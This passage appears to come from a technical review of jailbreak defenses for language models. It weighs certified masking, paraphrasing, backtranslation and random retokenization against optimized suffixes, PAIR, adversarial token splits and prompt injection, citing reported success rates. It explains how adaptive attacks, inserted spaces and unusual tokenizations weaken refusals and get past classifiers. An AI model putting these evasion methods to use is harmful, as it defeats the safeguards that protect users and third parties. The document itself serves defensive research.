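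Sampling is unnecessary when there are few possible masked copies. If only two of 20 words stay visible, there are 190 possible copies, so a defender could run them all with fewer calls than the 500 samples take. The defender would then know p exactly, provided the model always gives the same answer to the same input.

As Levine and Feizi point out, the certificate covers the vote over all possible copies, not the smaller vote a system takes in practice. It guarantees only that more than half of the attacked text's copies receive the right label. If 52% do, a vote over seven copies is right only about 54% of the time. Levine and Feizi therefore classify with a separate sampling procedure, which can return no answer when the leading classes are too close.

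A researcher certifies a clean test text whose correct label is known, whereas a deployed system may receive a text that an attacker has already changed. Because the β = 1 bound works in both directions, the system can still certify the text it receives. The vote would then give the same label to every text within the radius, including the original if the attacker stayed within it. But the correct label is not available to the system, so the certificate cannot establish whether the shared label is right.

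### The mask rates behind the published certificates

Zhang and colleagues tried mask rates from 10% to 90% and kept the one that gave the best certified accuracy on validation texts for each permitted change d. Ji and colleagues reprint the choices, which were as follows, in percent:

| Texts | Defense | d = 1–2 | d = 3 | d = 4 | d = 5 | d = 6 | d = 7 | d = 8–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
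| SST-2 | RanMASK | 10 | 10 | 10 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| SST-2 | SelfDenoise | 20 | 30 | 30 | 70 | 80 | 80 | 90 |
| AG News | RanMASK | 20 | 70 | 70 | 80 | 80 | 90 | 90 |
| AG News | SelfDenoise | 50 | 70 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 90 | 90 |

The mask rates on the left of the table are too low to certify even one changed word. At a mask rate of 30%, only 30% of copies hide a given word, so they cannot form a majority, however accurate the model is.

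Rounding probably explains why these rates were chosen anyway. In a 20-word review, 4% of the words is 0.8 of a word and 5% is exactly one. In a 40-word news item, 2% is 0.8 of a word and 3% is 1.2. If the program rounds dL down, it permits no changed words until d reaches 5% for the review and 3% for the news item. Below those values Δ is zero, so the condition requires only that p exceed one half. The best mask rate is then whichever leaves the model most accurate, and a low rate is usually enough. For both methods and both collections, the chosen rate jumps above 50% exactly at the value of d where the permitted change reaches one whole word in texts of these lengths.

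Every mask rate in the table that can certify a changed word is 70% or more, and at those rates SelfDenoise deletes the placeholders instead of filling them in. The published certificates therefore cover a real change only where the model has reconstructed nothing. This is an inference from the formula and the chosen rates, and Zhang and colleagues do not draw it. There is one small exception at a 50% mask rate, because a text with an odd number of words may have slightly more than half of them hidden. In a 41-word news item with 21 words hidden, one changed word could be certified if p exceeded 0.988. In principle, the formula also allows filling in at a mask rate of 60%, which can certify one changed word if p is above 0.90, but 60% was never the best rate in these tests.

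SelfDenoise certified more texts than RanMASK. At d = 5%, Zhang and colleagues report gains of 11.5% on SST-2 and 26.3% on AG News. These must be relative gains, because each figure comes from 100 test texts and a difference in percentage points would be a whole number. The actual gains were at most 10 reviews and 20 news items. On AG News, both methods hid 80% of the words at this setting. The main difference is that RanMASK left the placeholders in the text and SelfDenoise removed them. Alpaca had no training on texts with gaps, and it seems to have handled a short string of words better than a text consisting mostly of placeholders. This is useful to anyone who needs certificates from a frozen model, but it is not evidence that denoising helps.

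The certificates also don't cover the configuration that did well against DeepWordBug and TextBugger, because it used a mask rate of 5%, which is too low to certify anything. A guarantee requires masking more than half of the words, but Zhang and colleagues report clean accuracy only at 5%. Zeng and colleagues found it hard, or even impossible, to train a classifier for SST-2 at a mask rate of 90%, the rate that SelfDenoise used on that dataset for changes of 8% and more.

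When the classifier can be trained on masked text, certificates cover changes to more words. RanMASK certified more than half of the AG News texts against any change to five words, and more than half of the SST-2 texts against any change to two. Certifying against more changes lowers accuracy. *MaskPure* reports that RanMASK's accuracy on AG News fell from 96.2% at a mask rate of 40% to 91.1% at 90%, the rate that gave the five-word certificate.

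Some other entries in that comparison conflict with the formula. The median radius is listed as one word for MaskPure at mask rates from 10% to 50% and for RanMASK at 40% and 50%, where the largest possible radius is zero. It is listed as two for both methods at 60% and 70%, although two changed words are both hidden in fewer than half of the copies. A count that is one too high would explain all of these entries. The five-word radius at 90% could have the same error and really be four, but the formula allows five at that rate, so the table can't show whether the entry is wrong.

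### Synonyms and filtering in CluCERT

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, tried to obtain larger radii from models that they could reach only through an API. Their system first asks a language model to rank the words of the text by importance and drops the least informative ones. It then makes 1,000 copies of the shortened text, replacing random words with synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, and from similar sources. A smaller model converts each copy into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a clustering program groups copies with similar meanings. Only the largest group votes. The certificate has the form

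$$\underline{p}_c - \overline{p}_j > 2\gamma\Delta$$

for every competing class j. The left side is a lower bound on the leading class's share of the vote minus an upper bound on the competitor's. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, is meant to capture how reliably the replacement words preserve the meaning.

The tests used ChatGPT-3.5 and 2,000 examples from each of three collections: SST-2, AG News and GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. Wang and colleagues also gave RanMASK and SelfDenoise the shortened texts. The average certified radii, in words, were:

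| Method | SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| SelfDenoise | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT without clustering | 1.51 | 3.38 | 1.05 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

CluCERT's average radius is between a fifth and a half of a word larger than SelfDenoise's, and clustering accounts for less than half of the gain in each case. The radius also varies widely, and on SST-2 its standard deviation was as large as its average. CluCERT's advantage in speed is clearer. It looks up synonyms without calling a language model, and it produced 1,000 copies of a text about 6.8 times as fast as SelfDenoise.

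However, these radii are probably not guarantees against an attacker who edits the original text. The masking argument requires that a hidden word leave no trace in the copy, but a program has to use the original word to find a synonym for it. If the attacker changes "thoughtful" to "polite", the program will replace "polite" with a synonym of "polite", and the copy will differ from any copy of the clean text. Wang and colleagues formally define the replacement step as using only the masked text, which would be safe, but a synonym table needs the original word.

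The shortening step causes a second difficulty because the certificate counts changes to the shortened text, but the attacker edits the full text before the language model ranks its words. A single edit might alter the ranking and bring several different words into the shortened version. The filter causes a third difficulty because it selects copies by comparing them with the rest of the batch, so an attack that changes some copies may also change which of the others are counted in the vote. A proof for the whole system would have to bound all three effects.

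Wang and colleagues criticize SelfDenoise for not checking whether the words it fills in fit the context. A poor guess can make the model vote incorrectly and so lower p, but it can't invalidate the guarantee, because the filling step makes the same guesses with the same probabilities for identical masked copies. Checking the guesses could increase the radius, provided that the check, like the filling step, uses only the masked copy.

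### Why paraphrases and suffixes fall outside

A paraphraser reads every word, including the altered ones. In the formula, all L words are therefore visible, so Δ is 1 and no text can be certified. Voting over many random paraphrases doesn't help by itself, since the altered words can influence every one of them. To prove a guarantee, the defender would have to show that changing a few words can only slightly change the paraphraser's output. The paraphraser is itself a neural network that responds unpredictably to its input, so this is the same problem the front end was supposed to solve.

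The certificate therefore depends on the order of the steps. If a system hides 80% of the words before a paraphraser rewrites the rest, the masking certificate still applies because the paraphraser never sees the hidden words. However, with so few words to work from, the paraphrase might not be faithful to the original text.

The certificate also covers only word replacements. It compares two texts of the same length, position by position, so it doesn't cover words that an attacker adds or removes. This excludes even some of TextBugger's edits, because inserting a space into a word adds a word to the text and shifts every later word by one position. Ji and colleagues therefore claim certified robustness only against attacks that replace words.

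An optimized suffix adds many words at once, and this kind of certificate is impossible whenever the suffix is at least as long as the request. The attacker chooses that length. One could try to apply the theorem by treating the original request as if it ended in blank positions, which the attacker then filled. Suppose a 15-word request has a 20-word suffix. At a mask rate of 80%, seven of the 35 words stay visible, and all seven come from the request in only about one copy in 1,000. Even if a higher mask rate left only one word visible, that word would come from the suffix in 20 of 35 cases, so most copies would still contain part of the attack.

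Guarantees against added text need a different mechanism. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work that deletes tokens at random to certify models against suffixes and insertions. Deletion works here because, if it happens to remove everything the attacker added, the remaining text can match what deletion would have produced from the original request, whereas masking would leave extra placeholders. These certificates can cover very long suffixes, but their certified accuracy depends closely on how well a detector recognizes the original harmful text.

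Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, apply the masking count to jailbreaks by dividing a prompt into a fixed part and a part that the attacker can change. They derive a limit on the number of changed tokens. They also fine-tune the model to cope with the missing text, which a defender with a frozen model cannot do.

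## Paraphrasing a prompt before a chat model reads it

Paraphrasing has no provable robustness guarantee, so the evidence for it is experimental. Jain and colleagues took the idea from image defenses that encode a picture and redraw it with a generative model, aiming to keep the visible content and remove the attacker's fine adjustments. They reasoned that a language model paraphrasing a prompt might likewise preserve the request but fail to copy an optimized suffix exactly.

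### Results on optimized suffixes

Jain and colleagues used GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, as the paraphraser, with a one-line instruction to paraphrase the sentences that followed. The target model received only the rewrite, which was limited to 100 tokens. They set the paraphraser's temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of words, to 0.7, so rewrites of the same prompt could differ.

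They had optimized the suffixes against two open chat models with seven billion parameters, Vicuna and Guanaco, and reused them on Alpaca. The search did not take the paraphraser into account, so these were transfer attacks. The attack success rates, in percent, were:

| Model | Suffix, no defense | Suffix, paraphrased | Bare request, no suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79 | 5 | 5 |
| Guanaco | 96 | 33 | 31 |
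| Alpaca | 96 | 88 | 95 |

Vicuna complied with 5% of the harmful requests without the suffix, and paraphrasing the prompts with the suffix brought it back to that level. The suffix raised Guanaco's compliance from 31% to 96%, and paraphrasing lowered it to 33%. Alpaca complied with 95% of the requests without the suffix and 96% with it, so there was almost no increase for paraphrasing to reverse.

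Paraphrasing therefore restores a model's usual refusals, but it does not make a model refuse if it would have answered the harmful request anyway. A developer can estimate the result in advance by sending the model harmful requests with no attack attached.

Alpaca's rate fell to 88%, slightly below its baseline, because GPT-3.5 sometimes responded to a harmful request with an apology instead of a rewrite, and Alpaca then received the apology as its prompt. An attacker therefore has to get past the safety training of both models. An operator who used a paraphraser without safety training would lose this protection.

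The table may understate this effect. Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) point out in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* that the scoring in this experiment counts a reply as unsafe unless it contains a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". If Alpaca answered GPT-3.5's apology with a polite remark, that reply would have been counted as a successful attack, so the true share of harmful answers could be lower than 88%.

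### What rewriting costs ordinary users

Jain and colleagues measured the effect on harmless prompts with AlpacaEval, a benchmark that reports how often a judge prefers a model's answers to a reference model's. Paraphrasing lowered performance by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco. In rare cases, GPT-3.5 answered the instruction instead of paraphrasing it. The target model then received that answer as its prompt, and Vicuna thanked the user for the information. Jain and colleagues suspect that these failures explain part of the drop.

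They also expect more damage to prompts that contain worked examples, since the model is supposed to copy the pattern of the examples and a rewrite may change it. The same problem is likely wherever the exact text matters. If a user asks for the spelling mistakes in a paragraph, a paraphraser will probably correct them before the target model can find them. It could also rename a variable in code or reword a quotation the user wanted to identify. Separately, a pasted letter or report would not fit within the limit of 100 tokens, or roughly 75 English words.

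Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*, found a smaller loss, also with GPT-3.5 as the paraphraser. GPT-4 rated answers to the 80 harmless prompts in the MT-Bench benchmark from 1 to 10. Across three chat models, paraphrasing lowered the average rating by 0.11 to 0.28 points, or about 2 to 3%. The two findings are compatible, because a slight loss of quality can turn many narrow wins into defeats on AlpacaEval while barely changing an average rating. Neither figure separates the loss on simple questions, which usually survive rewording, from the loss on prompts that depend on exact text.

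Paraphrasing adds little computing time. In the same study, the average harmless prompt took 45.4 seconds with a paraphraser and 41.6 without one. Prompts with an optimized suffix took less time with the paraphraser (31.7 seconds) than without it (53.8), probably because the model refused more of them and refusals are shorter than full answers.

### Paraphrasing only suspicious prompts

Because paraphrasing worsens answers to harmless prompts, Jain and colleagues suggest combining the paraphraser with a detector. The system would rewrite only the prompts that the detector flags and send the rest to the target model unchanged. A false alarm would then result in a somewhat worse answer instead of a rejected prompt.

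Their detector measures perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability. Optimized suffixes have very high perplexity. A version that checks the prompt in short stretches caught every attacked prompt on all five models tested, but it also flagged about 9% of ordinary instructions. Jain and colleagues consider discarding that many untenable.

If rewriting a prompt lowers performance by 10% and the system rewrites 9% of harmless prompts, the overall loss is a little under 1%. This assumes that the flagged prompts are typical, which they probably aren't. Language models also assign low probability to code, tables and unusual names, and rewording is most likely to spoil prompts that contain them. The real loss would still be much smaller than from paraphrasing everything, but it would fall on the users who send these prompts.

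The detector also creates a way around the paraphraser, because any attack it misses reaches the target model unchanged. A perplexity filter misses fluent jailbreaks because they contain no improbable string. Gibberish can sometimes get through too. Jain and colleagues optimized suffixes to look more natural, and the most successful version, at 10 tokens long, obtained harmful answers for 52% of requests on average. The filter that checks short stretches of text let 32% of these suffixes through.

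Trained detectors have not solved this problem. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested four of them against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text, such as an email, that a model reads for someone else. Their adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three detectors and 71% of the time against the fourth. Nasr and colleagues still think detectors are worth having because they stop unsophisticated attacks. A paraphraser behind such a detector would mostly handle the same attacks.

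### Backtranslation

Wang and colleagues proposed inferring the user's request from the model's answer instead of the attacker's prompt. The target model first answers the original prompt. If it refuses, the user gets a standard refusal. Otherwise, a second model reads only the answer and guesses what request could have produced it, choosing the most harmful possibility if there are several. The target model then responds to the guessed request. If it refuses, the system refuses the original prompt too. Otherwise, the user receives the first answer unchanged.

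Like paraphrasing, backtranslation works with a frozen model and relies on its existing tendency to refuse harmful requests, but it is not strictly a front end because the model reads the original prompt first. In one example, an attacker put a request for a plan to steal from a charity inside a heist story. GPT-3.5 still wrote the plan when the paraphraser reworded the story, but it refused when backtranslation reduced the story to a bare request to steal.

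The tests used 50 harmful requests, and a different Vicuna model, with 13 billion parameters, made the guesses. Wang and colleagues define the defense success rate as 100% minus the ASR, so confused replies count as successes, which they don't under Ji and colleagues' definition. They also judged answers leniently, counting one as a jailbreak only if GPT-4 rated its harmfulness 10 on a scale of 1 to 10. The table gives defense success rates, in percent, for optimized suffixes and for PAIR's machine-rewritten requests.

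| Attack | Target model | No defense | Paraphrasing | Backtranslation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized suffix | GPT-3.5 | 94 | 100 | 100 |
| Optimized suffix | Llama 2 | 66 | 98 | 100 |
| Optimized suffix | Vicuna | 8 | 84 | 98 |
| PAIR, run on the bare model | GPT-3.5 | 36 | 78 | 88 |
| PAIR, run on the bare model | Llama 2 | 64 | 90 | 98 |
| PAIR, run on the bare model | Vicuna | 8 | 80 | 94 |
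| PAIR, run on the defended system | GPT-3.5 | 36 | 64 | 76 |
| PAIR, run on the defended system | Llama 2 | 64 | 54 | 94 |
| PAIR, run on the defended system | Vicuna | 8 | 4 | 56 |

Both defenses worked well against transfer attacks, with backtranslation modestly ahead. The gap widened when PAIR could query the defended system. On Vicuna, paraphrasing had stopped PAIR on 40 of the 50 requests, but now stopped it on only two. Backtranslation fell from 47 to 28. Paraphrasing gave Llama 2 no measurable protection in this test. PAIR failed on 54% of requests with paraphrasing and 64% without it, a difference small enough to be chance with 50 requests. Paraphrasing still helped GPT-3.5, where PAIR failed on 64% of requests with it and 36% without it.

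Wang and colleagues attribute backtranslation's advantage to attackers having less control over the answer than over the prompt, which they write. They can choose a prompt that still works after a rewrite, but a harmful answer that is useful to them tends to reveal the original request. This is a plausible explanation of the results on Vicuna, although PAIR still succeeded on 22 of the 50 requests.

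Two other comparisons favor backtranslation. On Vicuna, it stopped 96% of the prompts from AutoDAN, a program that evolves prompts by genetic search, while paraphrasing stopped 30%. On GPT-3.5, it stopped 70% of a set of persuasively worded requests, compared with 38% for paraphrasing. Wang and colleagues also tried ten fixed prefixes that people had used to jailbreak chat models. For one of these, Vicuna's defense success rate was lower with paraphrasing than with no defense. Jain and colleagues had found no case in which paraphrasing turned a failed attack on Vicuna into a successful one, but they tested only optimized suffixes.

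With backtranslation, the average harmless prompt took 86.9 seconds on Vicuna, about twice as long as with no defense. Stopping the second response after 20 tokens, which is usually enough to recognize a refusal, cut the time to 49.9 seconds and lowered the defense success rate against suffixes only from 98% to 96%.

The system can also refuse harmless prompts when the second model guesses the request badly. To limit this, it checks how probable the original answer would be if the guess were right, and ignores the guess if that probability is low. Without this check, Vicuna's average rating on MT-Bench fell from 6.80 to 6.11. With it, the rating was 6.34, still below the 6.69 that Vicuna scored with a paraphraser. The check requires the probabilities that the target model assigns to each token, which customers who receive only text from an API do not have. Wang and colleagues used it only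 on the open models. GPT-3.5 lost little without it, scoring 8.60 compared with 8.71 on its own.

### Attackers who know about the paraphraser

Jain and colleagues found that an attacker with full access to an open paraphrasing model could make it reproduce an attack string. They thought this would be much harder in the gray-box setting, where the attacker has neither the paraphraser's weights nor its instructions.

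Kim and colleagues tested a case between these two, with a closed paraphraser and open target models. To avoid disputes about what counts as harmful, they trained three target models never to write the word "purple", a harmless rule that a program can check. All three obeyed it every time on ordinary questions, but optimized suffixes made them break it in at least 96% of cases. When ChatGPT paraphrased the prompts first, the defense success rate (the share of replies without the word) rose to between 99.6% and 100%. As with Vicuna and Guanaco, paraphrasing restored the behavior that the models had shown without an attack.

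Kim and colleagues then designed an attack that accounted for the paraphraser. The defense success rate fell to 10.2% on an instruction-tuned Llama model, 37.5% on Vicuna and 17.9% on the chat version of Llama 2. Kim and colleagues had the weights of the target models but not of ChatGPT, the paraphraser, and they ran no search program against it, so keeping the paraphraser's weights secret gave little protection.

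Using a harmless word makes this test harder on paraphrasing in one respect. ChatGPT had no reason to refuse to rewrite a question about a color, but its safety training would probably have stopped some attempts that used a harmful request. Alpaca's results suggest that such refusals would not have changed the results much, at least with the GPT-3.5 of 2023.

An attacker can also exploit the randomness of the rewriting. If a given prompt survives a rewrite with probability q, and each attempt produces an independent rewrite, then at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability

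$$1-(1-q)^k$$

A prompt that survives paraphrasing 5% of the time has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. An ASR measured with one rewrite per prompt doesn't capture this. A service can limit repeated attempts, and voting over several rewrites might also help.

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, tested paraphrasing and seven other defenses on agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email or payment services. The attacker hid instructions in material that the tools returned, and the paraphrasing defense reworded this material before the agent read it. The tests used 100 cases, with one agent built on Vicuna and another on Llama 3. Attacks tailored to each defense succeeded in more than half of the cases every time.

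Those attackers had full access to the system, and the agent's own model did the paraphrasing, so the experiment does not represent a service with a secret paraphraser. Paraphrasing was also one of the four weaker defenses on the Vicuna agent even against simple attacks that were not designed to get around it, which is more relevant to such a service. Those attacks used instructions in plain language, with no optimized string for paraphrasing to destroy.

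In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) found that a related defense, rewording users' search queries, offers little protection against planted documents. It usually reduced retrieval of those documents by less than 10%, and an attacker who adapted to the rewording recovered the loss.

### Are attacks on text too weak and too expensive?

Jain and colleagues hoped that breaking paraphrasing would take too much computation to be practical. Searching for an optimized suffix took 100,000 to a million times as much computation as attacking an image classifier. A longer suffix does not necessarily help the attacker, because each added token multiplies the number of possible strings, and a search with a fixed amount of computation can examine only a tiny fraction of them. Jain and colleagues also pointed out that some industrial systems, such as Apple's Face ID, rely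 heavily on keeping their models secret.

The history of image defenses suggests the opposite, since most of them failed once researchers adapted their attacks. Jain and colleagues named one exception, a 2022 defense called DiffPure that adds noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model. Nobody had broken it when they wrote, although earlier analyses had hinted that it was insecure and just took a lot of computation to attack.

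*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) had already cautioned that the weaknesses of such defenses were not fully known for attackers with full access. Denoising calls a network many times in succession, so it is hard to calculate how a change to the image will affect the final answer. *DiffAttack* (2023) then introduced a more effective way to calculate this that also needed less memory. Compared with the best previous attacks, it lowered the accuracy of the defended classifiers by over 20% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, and by over 10% on ImageNet. Part of the apparent robustness had therefore come from the limits of earlier attacks, though the defenses still offered some protection.

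For text, Nasr and colleagues ran the broadest test, attacking 12 published defenses. The attack success rates originally reported for most of these defenses were near zero, but the new attacks exceeded 90% against most of the 12. The defenses were protective instructions, extra training, detectors, and methods that depend on a secret the attacker is assumed not to know. None was a paraphraser, so the results are only indirect evidence about paraphrasing, but they support the warning that Carlini and colleagues gave in 2019 about non-adaptive tests.

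The results from Nasr and colleagues also support part of the argument about weak search programs. Two years after the paraphrasing experiment, they still found gradient-based attacks on text unreliable. These attacks, like the search for optimized suffixes, use the model's internals to estimate which token changes will help. One succeeded 96% of the time against a defense based on an optimized instruction, but Nasr and colleagues generally recommend methods that propose whole prompts in ordinary text and use the model's responses to improve them. They used reinforcement learning, a search guided by a language model, and a competition with more than 500 human participants. On a selected group of defenses and tasks, the search guided by a language model succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded every time.

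Search methods have improved too. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes attacks on Google's Gemini 2.0. In preliminary tests, a search that used only the model's output probabilities was more efficient than the gradient-based suffix search that Jain and colleagues had used. Another method, which needed only the model's responses, achieved an ASR of nearly 100% in almost all settings. Each attack had to work across conversations that the attacker had not seen, which is harder than tricking the model once. The model had no defenses, such as paraphrasing, so these results concern the strength of text attacks in general.

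Nasr and colleagues also doubt that making attacks require more computation is enough protection. They argue that a defense isn't secure in the way encryption is if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in a day, because breaking encryption would take more computation than anyone has. Requiring more computation can still deter casual attackers. It does less against someone who has the computing power for one search and then shares the resulting prompt, although random rewriting may make a shared prompt less reliable.

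An adaptive attack on paraphrasing took little computation even in 2024. Wang and colleagues ran PAIR with 20 parallel conversations of three rounds each, so it tried at most 60 prompts per request. Without access to the weights of Vicuna or the paraphraser, it reduced the defense success rate to 4%. The suffix search had used 513,000 model evaluations, but the comparison is inexact because one suffix can serve many requests, while PAIR starts again with each.

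## Splitting the same text into different tokens

Retokenization keeps every character of a prompt and changes only the boundaries between tokens. Jain and colleagues tested it alongside paraphrasing, as a milder front end that might disrupt an attack without much effect on the model's answers to harmless prompts.

### How BPE-dropout works

Most language models split text by byte-pair encoding (BPE), which Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Broken Tokens?*. Before training, a program splits a large collection of text into single bytes, which for plain English are single characters. It then repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighboring pieces into a new piece until the vocabulary is large enough. To encode a prompt, the tokenizer splits it into bytes and applies the same merges in the same order, so a given text always produces the same tokens.

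*BPE-Dropout* (2019) introduced a random variant that skips each available merge with probability p at every step. Suppose a tokenizer builds "breaking" by assembling "break" and "ing" from letters and then merging the two. If it skips the last merge, the model receives "break" and "ing". If it also skips the merge that completes "ing", the model receives "break", "in" and "g". Setting p = 0 gives the usual tokens, and p = 1 leaves every letter separate. *BPE-Dropout* recommends random splits during training, usually with p = 0.1, and the usual tokens once the model is in use. The defense instead gives random splits to a model trained on the usual tokens.

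Jain and colleagues hypothesized that an optimized suffix relies on a specific combination of tokens, so splitting those tokens into smaller ones might disable it. They expected the model to still be able to read ordinary text, because misspellings in its training data have already exposed it to many broken-up words.

Retokenization requires the defender to give the model tokens instead of text. The company that operates the model can do this, as can anyone who runs an open-weight model. Customers of a text-only API cannot, because the API runs its own tokenizer, but they can still paraphrase. Retokenization also splits the same text into more tokens, so the prompt takes up more of the model's input window.

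### Results on optimized suffixes

Jain and colleagues tried dropout rates from 0.2 to 0.8 on Vicuna and Guanaco, and also on Falcon, an open model with a different vocabulary. Because the splits are random, they averaged four runs. A rate of 0.4 worked best for Vicuna and Guanaco. The attack success rates at that rate, in percent, were:

| Model | Suffix, usual tokens | Suffix, random tokens | Bare request, usual tokens | Bare request, random tokens |
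|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79 | 52 | 6 | 11 |
| Guanaco | 95 | 52 | 31 | 33 |
| Falcon | 70 | 78 | 78 | 73 |

With random retokenization, the attack still succeeded on about half of the requests to Vicuna and Guanaco, whereas paraphrasing had brought both models back to roughly their rates without a suffix. The suffix raised Vicuna's compliance by 73 percentage points with the usual tokens and by 41 with random ones, so retokenization removed a little under half of its effect. On Guanaco, retokenization removed about 70%. Falcon complied with more requests without the suffix than with it, so there was no such effect to remove.

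These results support only a weak form of the hypothesis. At a dropout rate of 0.4, a 20-token suffix almost never keeps all its original tokens. Even if only ten of them required a merge, all ten would stay whole roughly 1% of the time or less. If the suffix needed its exact tokens, nearly every attack should have failed. Splitting the tokens clearly weakens the suffix, but the pieces seem to retain much of its effect on Vicuna.

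For their adaptive test, Jain and colleagues optimized a string of single characters without dropout. It did no better than the original suffix against the defended Vicuna and Guanaco, and only slightly better against Falcon (81% compared with 78%).

Retokenization was not clearly less damaging than paraphrasing. On AlpacaEval, Vicuna's win rate fell from 54.41% to 47.64% and Guanaco's from 53.23% to 48.94%, relative losses of about 12% and 8%. Paraphrasing had lowered Vicuna's win rate slightly less and Guanaco's more.

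Higher dropout rates can make the prompt unintelligible. Jain and colleagues give an example of a harmful request with a suffix. Vicuna answered the request when it was tokenized as usual and refused it at a dropout rate of 0.4. At 0.8, Vicuna replied that it wasn't sure what the user was asking, which lowers the ASR without raising the DSR.

This kind of confusion accounts for part of the protection in a larger test. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) applied retokenization to 59 models with between 135 million and five billion parameters. For most of the 11 attacks, the average ASR fell to nearly 20%, and optimized suffixes were among the attacks it disrupted most. The StableLM models still had an ASR of 20 to 60% after retokenization. One model, MobiLlama, read "identity theft" as "identify the ft" and gave an irrelevant but harmless answer. A user with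 a legitimate question about identity theft would presumably have received the same nonsense.

Results for retokenization also depend on the dropout rate. *SafeDecoding* (2024), which proposes a different defense, compares it with retokenization at a rate of 0.2. The paper credits this setting to Jain and colleagues, but they found that 0.4 worked better, so the comparison uses a weaker version of the front end.

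### How well newer models read unusual tokens

The other half of the hypothesis, that models can still handle ordinary text when it is split differently, has more support. Zheng and colleagues tested three open chat models on 20 benchmarks with randomly split prompts. Qwen 2.5 kept 93.4% of its usual performance, Llama 3.1 kept 87.7% and OLMo 2 kept 73.1%. The models that did best with the usual tokens also kept the most. With a separate token for every character, the figures were 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0%. They also varied the dropout rate from 0.1 to 0.9 and found that finer splits generally lowered performance more.

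Some losses were much larger than average. On the harder set of ARC science questions, OLMo 2's score fell from 77.0% to 39.6%, while Qwen 2.5's fell only from 86.4% to 84.6%. Losses were smaller in open-ended conversation. A version of AlpacaEval compared each model's answers with its own answers to normally tokenized prompts, so a 50% win rate would mean no loss. The win rates were between 44.3% and 47.9%.

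Zheng and colleagues also asked Llama 3.1 to repeat words split into unusual tokens, correcting any typos, and it gave the right word 92% of the time. When shown a misspelled word alongside a correctly spelled one split into unusual tokens, it identified the misspelled word 55.8% of the time, little better than chance. Llama 3.1 therefore seems to treat a retokenized prompt much like a badly typed one, and it can usually work out the intended words. This may explain why optimized suffixes partly survive retokenization, since a model that can reassemble "breaking" from its pieces may also be able to reassemble some of the suffix.

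Random splits do less harm in English than in many other languages. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, tested models on six tasks in 27 languages. Random splits lowered average performance by about 24% for Llama 3.1, 11% for Qwen 3 and 10% for Gemma 3. Performance tended to fall more in languages whose words the tokenizer already breaks into more pieces. The loss largely remained when they used only random splits with about as many tokens as the usual split, so longer input cannot be the whole explanation. A developer who tested a retokenizer only in English would underestimate how much it harms users writing in languages such as Basque or Hungarian.

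Larger models lost somewhat less. On MLQA, a multilingual question-answering task, the relative loss was 14.6% for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and 10.8% for the 14-billion-parameter one. All the models in both studies are small compared with the leading models of 2026, which may handle unusual tokens better.

### Why refusals can weaken

Random token splits seem to affect a chat model's ability to recognize a harmful request differently from its ability to understand one. Jain and colleagues found that dropout made the models more willing to answer harmful requests that had no suffix. Vicuna's compliance rose from 6% to 11% at a dropout rate of 0.4. At higher rates, Guanaco complied almost as often without the suffix as with it, and a manual check confirmed that its answers were coherent. Jain and colleagues concluded that the models had been trained to refuse harmful requests in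 their usual tokens, and that the refusals did not carry over well to other splits.

Vicuna's five-point rise could be chance, but later work found the same weakness in newer models. In *Adversarial Tokenization*, Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025) split one harmful request into tokens in many random ways, sent each version to small versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, and scored how fully each answer complied. The models tended to comply least when the request was split in the usual way, and random splits that differed enough from it could produce harmful answers. A single request is weak evidence, but the result is relevant because a retokenization front end would also split text randomly.

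Geh and colleagues then searched for the most damaging splits. On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the average score rose from about 0.02 to 0.28 for Llama 3, 0.15 for Gemma 2 and 0.21 for OLMo 2, with the text unchanged. The splits they found for Llama 3 also got 16% of these requests past Llama Guard, a separate safety classifier, compared with 3% for the usual tokens. These are worst cases, and random splits should do less damage on average.

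They attribute the contrast to a difference in the amount of training. A model learns what words mean from an enormous amount of text, enough for that meaning to carry over to unusual splits. It learns to refuse from far fewer examples, all in the usual tokens, so its refusals are tied more closely to those tokens.

An attacker can use this weakness directly only by submitting tokens, which a text-only service doesn't accept. Geh and colleagues discuss a defense that does the opposite of BPE-dropout by converting all input back into the usual tokens. A text-only service already does this when it encodes a prompt. Adding random retokenization removes that protection, because the model then receives unusual splits of every harmful request, including requests from people who use no attack technique.

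Li, Wu and Liu (2026), in *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary*, traced the weakness to particular words. They inserted spaces inside words, which forces the tokenizer to split them but also changes the text, so the method is similar but not identical to retokenization. They then compared how strongly five open models favored a refusal or an agreement as the first word of the reply. By searching for the most damaging places to insert spaces, they reversed the preference on 80 to 100% of the requests that each model had been inclined to refuse. The models then wrote something harmful in 48% of the reversed cases. In a separate test, altering words that marked a request as dangerous generally weakened refusals more than altering neutral words did. Dropout doesn't target those words, which may be why it raised Vicuna's compliance so little.

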